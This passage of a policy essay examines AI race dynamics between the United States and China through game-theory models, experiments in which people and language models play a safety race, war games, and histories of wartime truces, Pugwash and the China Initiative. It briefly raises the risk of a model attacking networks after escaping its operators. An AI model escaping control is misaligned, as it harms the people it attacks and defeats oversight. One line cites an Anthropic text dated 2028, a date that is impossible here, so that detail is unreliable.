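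A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. A player who finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for instance, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although they had announced in advance that they expected safer play at the higher maximum. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

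The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants' first moves. After a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate instead linked a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

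Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that neither pattern proves a cause. They found both after their original predictions had failed, and each player's position depended on earlier choices. Still, the copying is notable because fear of losing the prize, or simple imitation, was enough to produce it among strangers with no history of conflict.

The setbacks in this game hurt only the player who caused them. A real AI disaster might hurt the loser of the race as much as the winner, which would give both more reason for caution. Each would also have reason to worry about the other's choices, an effect the experiment could not measure.

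### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Players with similar averages could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was almost the same as people's, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. For people, that move was by far the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, seemed to respond mainly to its rival's last move, although it chose Unsafe much less often.

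Such models probably don't always understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules before it played. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

When a prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues also wrote prompts in which the executive believes either that companies do better through mutual restraint or that they do better only at each other's expense. Such prompts resemble a change in e, but how a model acts when instructed to be adversarial is weak evidence of how a government with adversarial beliefs would act.

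The study also shows why the effect of falling behind is hard to isolate. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). With prompts that encouraged risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to get ahead in the first place. The same problem affects the human data.

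### When two firms slow down

In Armstrong's model, the teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other, whereas real companies can watch a rival and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe to build, at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. If either firm goes above that level, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm that keeps exactly to the safe level is "pacing". Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

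Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two thresholds:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the thresholds | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In one example of the middle case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For every unit of current profit, two level firms earn 0.4 if they pace together and 0.345 if they race, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Neither firm gains by slowing down first, although pacing would last once both had begun.

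The number β is the closest thing to enmity here, because it measures how much one firm's progress hurts the other. If the risk above the safe level is constant, raising β from 1 to 1.8 lowers the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the second at 1. Firms that do each other more harm gain less from racing together, so, unexpectedly, they can sustain pacing at lower levels of risk. They can still get stuck in a race, and the outcome depends more on what each firm expects of the other.

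### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh represent models that companies keep in-house by adding a delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

In the example above, with a constant risk of 0.9, a firm that raced in secret and was never found out would earn about 0.417, more than the 0.4 from pacing. If its rival noticed at once and started racing too, it would earn 0.345. Firms in this example can therefore sustain pacing if detection is delayed only briefly, but not if the delay is long. When the danger is high enough, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is. When the danger is low enough, they cannot sustain it even if the delay is very short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside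 companies could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. The results differ because the teams can use the information differently. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and make one final choice, so they mainly use the information to decide when to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so knowledge discourages cheating. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), likewise finds that fast monitoring limits how far two firms race, because a firm gains little by continuing if its rival would soon learn that the firm had stopped.

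Real developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. That favours openness about how advanced a rival's models are, at least where a company or government can respond when it sees a rival speeding up.

### A race for a commercial prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. Three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

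Each of the three companies wants a commercial prize that it is more likely to win by arriving early. Each also counts only a third of the danger its research creates, because the other two bear the rest. The risk would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, or to 33% if each company instead had to count all the danger from its own research.

The direction of Gan's result is more credible than its size, because he chose many of the inputs to illustrate a scenario. The 75% starting risk comes from a forecasting group's worked example, and he set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would use half their computing power for research. When he started from a risk of 25% instead, the prize explained less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which he could remove the forces.

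In Gan's model, if a single company slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall only from 75% to 57%. He also considers the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model the companies would keep racing.

More competitors also raise the risk here. In Gan's main case, the risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

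Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published all its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would read what the companies published.

### Which dangers depend on enmity

The companies in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's have no stated enmity, but a prize that only one company can win has the same effect. In Gan's main case, the winner's stake is worth four times a loser's, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A rival's victory is therefore worth a quarter of one's own, which in Armstrong's terms is an enmity (e) of 0.75. Two companies with no quarrel can thus have more enmity, in this technical sense, than two governments that distrust each other but expect to share the benefits of AI.

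In Armstrong's model, lowering enmity (e) to 0 removes all the danger if teams know either everyone's capability or no one's. If each team knows only its own, the formula still gives two teams a 33% risk at μ = 1. Gan finds another danger that does not depend on wanting to beat a rival. When he makes the prize independent of speed, the companies still run a 12% risk, twice as high as under the common rule, because they are slightly impatient and each ignores most of the danger to the others. Reconciling two rivals would not remove this risk, but a rule binding both could.

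*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) appears to give rivalry a larger role, but its conclusion that countries will cut alignment work to the minimum does not depend on its "rivalry coefficient". The paper defines a country's security as its own capability minus the coefficient times its rival's capability. Even if the coefficient were zero, each country would want more capability, and alignment work would slow its progress. The formula leads to a race because it leaves out the harm a disaster would cause.

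The copying in the laboratory race happened without hostility between the players, though only when there was a prize. Nobody has yet tested Armstrong's main claim with an experiment in which people play the same race, with the same risk of a shared disaster, and only the harm from a rival's victory changes.

### What the models leave out

Enmity never changes in Armstrong's model, so the model leaves out the security dilemma, in which one side's rush would raise the other's e.

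Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety work always slows a team down. But some safety work makes products more reliable, and a team can share what it learns with a rival. A safety method that both sides could use with little loss of speed would reduce the danger without changing who was ahead or how the two sides felt about it.

Role-playing games include some of the politics that the equations omit. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, usually American and Chinese. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). Players often stole one another's models and research secrets. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and stressed safety to officials while often neglecting it internally. When one bloc was about to win, the other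 often used military force to stop it. Players often deceived one another even after they had agreed to slow down.

Often, several teams reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Such ties, which Armstrong's model cannot produce, may weaken the case for racing, because a team that expects to tie gains less by rushing.

These observations come from three people who ran the games, which were designed partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The observations show what players do in an exercise about dangerous AI and are poor evidence of how often governments would do the same.

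The organisers came to believe that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In Armstrong's terms, such a guarantee would lower enmity (e), because a government that expected to survive its rival's victory would have less to fear from losing. But that government would have to trust its rival to honour the guarantee after winning.

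## Whether states can be adversaries without hostility between individuals

In models of an AI race, enmity measures a competitor's preferences, so two governments can have high enmity while their citizens get on well. Real people may find it harder to keep enmity between governments out of their personal relations. Personal hostility is dislike, suspicion or ill-treatment of individuals because of their country or employer. A visa officer who rejects a student because of her nationality is hostile to her in this sense, even if he has nothing against her.

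The claim that states can be adversaries without personal hostility can mean three things. The first is that it is possible, which one good example would prove. The second is that it is psychologically stable, so that people can regard a foreign government as dangerous for years without coming to distrust its citizens. The third is that institutions such as courts, universities and companies can keep the conflict from reaching individuals, whatever people feel about each other. History supports the first, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

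### Schmitt's public enemy

The best-known argument for separating public enmity from private hatred comes from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist whose ideas Mouffe adapted. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. By an enemy he meant a group that one's own group might have to fight, not a competitor or a private opponent whom one hates. He used the Latin *hostis* for a public enemy and *inimicus* for a private one, since German has a single word for both. The Latin Bible uses *inimicus* in the command to love one's enemies, so Schmitt thought the command applied only to private enemies and had never obliged Christians to surrender to a Muslim army.

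Schmitt also separated enmity from moral judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010), he thought a group could be enemies with people it considered good and at peace with people it considered bad. Enmity in his sense is more extreme than an adversarial relationship, because it requires a real possibility of killing. If people can fight a war without hating each other, withholding computer chips from each other surely doesn't require hatred either.

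This shows only that hatred and political enmity are different things. They could still usually occur together, as smoke and fire do.

Schmitt's own conduct is a reason to be wary of his theory. He sided with the Nazis after they took power in 1933, defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and worked to purge German law of Jewish influence. Scholars disagree about whether he acted from ambition or conviction, but his theory is compatible with what he did either way. In a later edition of its entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schmitt wanted everyone in a state to agree on who the enemy was, and that a dictator might have to suppress or expel those who did not. Having a public enemy abroad therefore creates enemies among individuals at home. This is the most damaging objection for anyone who hopes to keep rivalry between states away from private people.

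Schmitt also compared a threatened nation to a person acting in self-defence. The comparison is weak, because a political community can end while all its members survive. The encyclopedia adds that distinguishing friend from enemy partly creates the community it is supposed to protect. A nation that names an enemy is therefore making a choice about itself as well as responding to a danger. Similarly, Wendt argues that states may come to need their enemies.

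A conflict between states can harm people even when nobody hates them personally. In Schmitt's account, soldiers kill people simply for belonging to the hostile group, and the victims are no better off for being killed without malice. Someone who loses a job or a visa because of a quarrel between governments is also harmed without malice, though less severely.

### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers in the First World War showed that states can be at war without hostility between the individuals fighting. The political scientist Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a system called "live and let live", in which units facing each other on the Western Front avoided harming each other between major battles. He relies on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from almost every British division, along with some French and German material.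 The truces lasted from a few minutes to several months, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*.

Some truces probably began at mealtimes, when both sides fetched their rations after dark and each noticed that the other was quiet. Elsewhere heavy rain stopped the fighting, and the men did not start again when it cleared. Commanders easily suppressed truces that soldiers had arranged by shouting across the lines, and they punished whole battalions for them. The truces that survived were unspoken. In one sector the German guns fired so regularly that a British colonel knew to the minute when and where the next shell would land. This let the German command believe that its gunners were fighting, while the British soldiers knew when to keep away.

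The men backed up their restraint with threats. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do, and units often answered one attack with two or three. A battalion leaving the line explained the local customs to its replacement.

Axelrod treats this as a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat. In his account, a unit gained on any one day by weakening the enemy, because that would help it survive the next big battle, but both sides did better if neither fired than if both did. Since the same units faced each other for long periods, each could retaliate later if the other fired. Andrew Gelman, writing in Good Authority, and Joanne Gowa, in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book, argue that the game does not fit, because it requires soldiers to gain something by shooting at a quiet enemy. If shooting mainly drew return fire, they were not tempted to shoot. Whichever explanation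 of their restraint is right, men whose countries were trying to destroy each other's armies did not treat one another as personal enemies.

The soldiers' feelings seem to have followed their behaviour. During one truce, shells landed near British and German soldiers who were standing on their parapets. A German from a Saxon unit climbed back onto the parapet, shouted an apology and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod thinks months of restraint had made the two sides care about each other's welfare.

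The same process worked in reverse when the commanders ordered raids, in which 10 to 200 men attacked the enemy's trenches to kill or capture the soldiers in them. Headquarters could not tell whether a man was aiming to miss, but it could check a raid, which produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. The British command wanted to impress its French allies and did not realise that it was destroying the truces. After a raid neither side knew what the other would do next, and soldiers came to see revenge as a duty to dead friends.

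The truces show that low hostility is possible but suggest that it is fragile. They lasted while soldiers could decide for themselves how hard to fight. Once their superiors demanded aggression that they could verify, the soldiers' private goodwill soon ended.

### Cold War scientists at Pugwash

Scientists had more freedom than soldiers, and some from opposing sides of the Cold War met for decades. The Pugwash meetings grew out of a 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, including seven Americans, three Soviet citizens and one Chinese physicist. They came as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The meetings continued through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In 1995, Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American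 atomic bomb project and helped found the meetings.

Pugwash is better evidence of stability than the trenches are, since it outlasted the Cold War. But the participants were few, already cared about arms control, and spent only days at a time together. The Soviet government also decided which of its scientists could travel. The contact depended on both governments' permission, and the Soviet participants could hardly have kept it going if their government had withdrawn it.

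### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

American and Chinese AI researchers mix far more than Cold War physicists did, because many of the people who build American AI come from China. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were born in China.

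Most Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere. The period included the pandemic, the China Initiative and the first big export controls on chips, which might have led more of them to leave. The United States treats China as an adversary in AI, but it has depended on Chinese-born people to stay ahead, and its companies have continued to trust them with valuable work.

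The figures are less informative about newcomers, because someone with a house, a career and children at an American school will put up with more than a student choosing where to apply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees signs in limited data that the United States is becoming less able to attract Chinese talent. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that he now finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities.

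### Joint papers since 2019

Joint research between the United States and China has suffered more than research inside American laboratories. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers published from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and describe a split since 2022 into two groups, one around each country. Marina Zhang, the lead author, told The Wire China that joint work between the two countries peaked in 2019.

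Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), found that the number of joint US-Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, although it grew by only 2.1% in the last of those years. Over much the same period, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that the two countries were writing fewer papers together than expected, and that the shortfall was growing. Both results can be true because AI research was growing so fast that the number of joint papers could rise and still fall further below the expected number.

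Joint work continues. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, a study for WIRED, Knight counted 141 papers at the 2025 conference that involved laboratories in both countries, or 2.7% of the total. The year before, there were 134 out of 4,497, or 3.0%. Llama, Meta's open-weight model, also featured in 106 Chinese papers, so researchers can build on each other's work without meeting or writing a paper together.

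A fall in co-authorship is an uncertain sign of hostility. Chinese laboratories may need foreign partners less than they used to, and companies in both countries now keep much of their best research secret. The fall also extends beyond AI. Scientific American reports that the share of China's scientific papers with American co-authors shrank between 2017 and 2023, the largest decline of any country in the analysis.

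A dispute over the NeurIPS conference in March 2026 shows more directly how conflict between governments can affect individuals. The organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad US sanctions database, which implied that people at dozens of Chinese institutions could not submit papers. China had just overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented at the conference. Four days later the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and said they had meant to refer only to a narrower list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers.

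The correction came too late to restore confidence. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott, and it still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. One Chinese researcher, who had helped run earlier conferences, told The Wire China that many of his peers would stay away because they feared seeming "politically incorrect". None of this required anyone to dislike a foreign colleague. Like the British command, the association had found a form of loyalty it could check, and scientists adjusted their behaviour accordingly.

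Americans have also been cautious. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for the 2025 conference, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. He has seen very few collaborations between the two countries, if any. Knight's count shows that collaboration is more common than Ren's impression suggests, but he may be right about how the people around him behave.

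Both countries lose something when their researchers stop working together. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* states its main finding in its title, though the researchers who find foreign partners may well be better to begin with.

### The China Initiative and its effects

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. In practice, it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often because they had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academics were openly investigated and two dozen charged. The department dropped the name in February 2022. That month, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative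 had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing to China.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the most famous target of the China Initiative. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up. He has since moved from semiconductors to the study of fluids.

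Fear spread well beyond the people under investigation. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Now want to avoid applying for federal grants (share of those who have held one) | 45% |
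| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

People with a grievance were more likely to answer, so Xie and colleagues warn that the results may exaggerate the harm. However, two similar surveys gave consistent results. Nearly nine in ten respondents still wanted to help American science, though many were afraid of the American government.

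In the previous year, 83% of them had also been insulted outside work. Government investigations (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) were almost equally common reasons for feeling unsafe. The survey took place during the pandemic, which also fed hostility towards Asians, so the fear cannot all be attributed to rivalry between the two states.

Records of grants and publications avoid some of these problems. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. It compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison would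 predict. By the end of 2021, about 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others.

This does not prove that officials turned them down, because scientists who are afraid of making a mistake on a federal form may not apply at all. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that many did not. Border closures during the pandemic may also have hurt scientists with collaborators in China more than others. Still, the same research is lost whether officials reject an application unfairly or a frightened scientist never submits one.

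Li and colleagues found that both Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors lost funding, so the losses were linked to professional ties as well as to ancestry. Many scientists protected themselves by changing topics, but this did not significantly reduce losses for Asian scientists (whom the researchers identified by name), junior scientists, or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. Asian scientists without Chinese co-authors changed topics about as much as those who had them. Li and colleagues suggest that the scientists without Chinese co-authors also expected scrutiny, although other explanations are possible.

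The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran a separate investigation into undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had worked or planned to work with people in China. They were reluctant to start new projects there, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years. The agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, as *Pandora's Box* records. She called this an unintended consequence, which may well be true, since an institution can fail to protect individuals without anyone in charge wanting to harm them.

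These policies may have strengthened the adversary. Zhu Songchun ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he returned to China, where he later directed a state-backed programme to develop AGI. When he announced in 2019 that he was going home, an article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending such people back. China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige, and their numbers had been rising for years before 2018. Xie and colleagues found that the rise then sped up in most fields, so the investigations probably contributed to it.

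Restrictions based on nationality continued after the China Initiative ended. In mid-2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students in sensitive fields, according to The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025). The Commerce Department's foreign-adversary rule also covers Chinese citizens on temporary visas, whatever they think of the Chinese government. Some screening is hard to avoid, because governments recruit spies and Chinese law lets the government demand help from its citizens. But checking what people have done or who pays them affects fewer innocent people than checking where they were born.

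### What Americans think of China and of Chinese people

Most Americans do not call China an enemy. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report surveys by the Pew Research Center that asked whether China is an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States:

| | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 33% | 28% |
| Competitor | 56% | 60% |
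| Partner | About 10% | About 10% |

In 2024, 42% of Americans surveyed by Pew called China an "enemy". Democrats account for most of the latest fall in that share. Only 14% of them now choose the word, compared with 44% of Republicans and 55% of older Republicans. Pew did not offer "adversary" as an answer, so people who expect harm from China but do not want to defeat it had to pick a word that was too strong or too weak.

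In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that they had an unfavourable opinion of China. Pew's figures imply that at least four in ten dislike China without calling it an enemy. But respondents could take "China" to mean the government, the country or the people, and the figures don't distinguish between these.

*When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* (Lee, 2022) describes experiments by the researchers Qian He and Yu Xie in which Americans rated Chinese people in China, Japanese people in Japan and East Asians in the United States. They rated the Chinese in China lowest on trustworthiness, morality and warmth, but not on competence. The bias was greatest among people who saw China as a threat, and Lee writes that the experiments show this perception is a cause of the bias. Many Americans evidently let their view of a dangerous state affect their view of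 its citizens.

Americans did make other distinctions. On average, they rated the Japanese about as well as East Asians in the United States, so they were not simply reacting to foreigners or to Asians. Americans in mostly Democratic counties thought better of Asian Americans than of people in China, but those in Republican counties rated the two groups equally poorly on trustworthiness and morality.

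News about Chinese espionage can lower Americans' opinions of Chinese Americans. In an experiment described in The Diplomat, about 2,000 Americans read short news items and then rated 18 invented job applicants, all born in the United States. Participants who had read about Chinese espionage gave Chinese American applicants lower marks for qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness if the job was in marketing or in computing for a government contractor, but not if it was teaching history in a public school. Stories about China's domestic policies had no effect on the ratings.

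The penalty appeared only where a spy might find something worth stealing, which suggests that people were thinking about security, however unfairly. AI companies also have plenty worth stealing. Participants who read about Chinese spies also marked down Russian Americans, so suspicion of one adversary spread to people associated with another. The paper describes the effects as limited in size and scope, and ratings of imaginary applicants may not match what employers do. The experiment also concerned espionage, which is a more personal accusation than the claim that America is in a race with China, so its results don't measure the effect of the words "arms race".

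People can be hostile to each other even when their countries are not adversaries. In 1982 two white car workers in Detroit beat a young draftsman, Vincent Chin, to death after one of them blamed people like him for lost jobs. They resented Japan, although Chin was Chinese American. Japan was an American ally that made popular cars, and by the tests that separate a competitor from an adversary, it was a competitor.

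Nearly all of this research comes from the United States. It provides little evidence about how Chinese people treat Americans or how Chinese scientists with American ties fare at home.

### A researcher who left over a word

Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. He resigned in September 2025 and was at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and mentions a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He says the rest of his reasons involve internal information he cannot share.

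Yao does not report that anyone at Anthropic treated him badly. He still describes the company as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI, and he believes that most of its employees would disagree with the statement. His colleagues seem to have kept a view about a state separate from how they treated a person, as Schmitt thought possible. Even so, Yao saw no way to stay.

This is one man's account, and he gives more weight to reasons he does not disclose. But it shows a harm that surveys of prejudice would miss. When a company calls a country an adversary, it is referring to the government, but an employee from that country may feel that the word applies to him too. Anthropic later took care in *2028* to distinguish the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people. That may help, although nobody has tested whether such wording changes how Chinese-born employees feel.

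His move from one American company to another also shows how corporate rivalry differs from rivalry between states. Anthropic and Google compete hard for customers and researchers, yet Yao could move between them within days and leave on good terms. Neither company had reason to think that working for the other made him dangerous.

### Whether friendly ties soften policy

If hostility between states can spread to individuals, friendship between individuals might also improve relations between states. Psychologists have studied a version of this idea since 1954, when Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice if the groups have equal status and common goals, they cooperate, and the authorities support the contact. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies and found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, with an average correlation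 of about −0.2.

The link between contact and tolerance is modest, and part of it may exist because tolerant people seek out contact. Researchers can rule this out by assigning contact at random. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues found only 27 such experiments that measured effects at least a day later. Most reported some benefit, but they provide little evidence about adults' views of a foreign power.

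Allport's last condition, support from the authorities, is a serious problem between adversaries, because the authorities are the ones who withdraw it. Scientists can provide the common goals and equal status themselves, but they cannot make their governments approve. The attacks on Senator Bernie Sanders over his event with two Chinese scientists show that even a public discussion can attract suspicion in the United States.

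Contact between individuals changes the attitudes of the people who take part, but they rarely make policy. The truces in the trenches of the First World War did nothing to bring the governments closer to peace. AI research ties between the United States and China were strongest between 2017 and 2021, when the United States launched the China Initiative and tightened restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Broad controls on AI chips followed in 2022. Policy might have been harsher without those ties, but they did not stop it from hardening.

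People who have spent years in the other country do not all favour restraint. Zhu Songchun built his career in the United States and then, according to The Economist, resisted limits on AI development in China. Andrew Yao also spent decades at American universities, but after returning to China he became one of its most prominent voices on the dangers of AI.

Employees like Yao Shunyu may make policy less friendly by leaving. The people who object most to an adversarial stance are the most likely to resign over it, which leaves fewer people inside the company to argue against it. Anthropic has since described China in much the same terms.

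Pugwash is a more encouraging example, though its influence did not come from friendship alone. From 1964, American scientists used its meetings to argue that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. Soviet officials at first found this absurd, since such defences seemed harmless to them. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Both also wanted to avoid the expense, and nobody can say how much the scientists contributed. But Soviet scientists had heard the argument from people they knew and could repeat it in Moscow. Officials there could accept it for the sake of Soviet security without thinking any better of the United States.

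## Why adversaries cooperate, and which safety research they can share

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) why it makes sense for rivals to strike bargains like the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. They used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence or lowers the cost of preparing for it. Two countries have a reason to cooperate this way once both see a disaster they want to avoid.

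Arms control in this sense is part of defence policy. It may leave a country with as many weapons as before, as Schelling noted the same year in *The Future of Arms Control*. Suppose two countries keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy them. If a radar fault looks like an attack, the government that sees it will think it has only minutes to fire its missiles before losing them. If its missiles are on submarines, it can wait to find out whether the attack is real. Each country therefore gains when the other's missiles become harder to destroy, even though those missiles threaten its own cities.

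In a later preface to *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling recalls a former British defence minister telling him how much the book had helped his thinking. The minister had known that enemies could have common interests, but had assumed these were separate from the conflict. With missiles, the common interest is part of the conflict, because a country needs its enemy to keep safe the same weapons that threaten it. This is also true of powerful AI models. A Chinese model that could attack American networks on command could also attack them after escaping its operators.

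Rival AI powers can cooperate on safety without being friends or trusting each other's goodwill, as long as each believes that the other wants to protect itself. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation. As in a stag hunt, each side may hold back because it isn't sure enough that the other will cooperate.

### Nuclear locks, Open Skies and a fusion reactor

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology.

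Some dangers are beyond any one country's control. Criminals use cryptocurrency to move money across borders, and in 2024 the United States and China agreed to fight this together. They have the same reason to cooperate against a criminal in a third country who uses an American or Chinese model to attack hospitals in both countries.

A country may also share a technology because it wants its rival to be safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States benefited from Soviet locks. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about American weapons.

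The United States did not do the same for every nuclear power. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between experts helped make sharing with the Soviet Union possible, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness once it had better control of them, which could raise the overall danger. Even one-sided sharing therefore depends on contact between the two sides and on a guess about how the recipient will behave once it feels safer.

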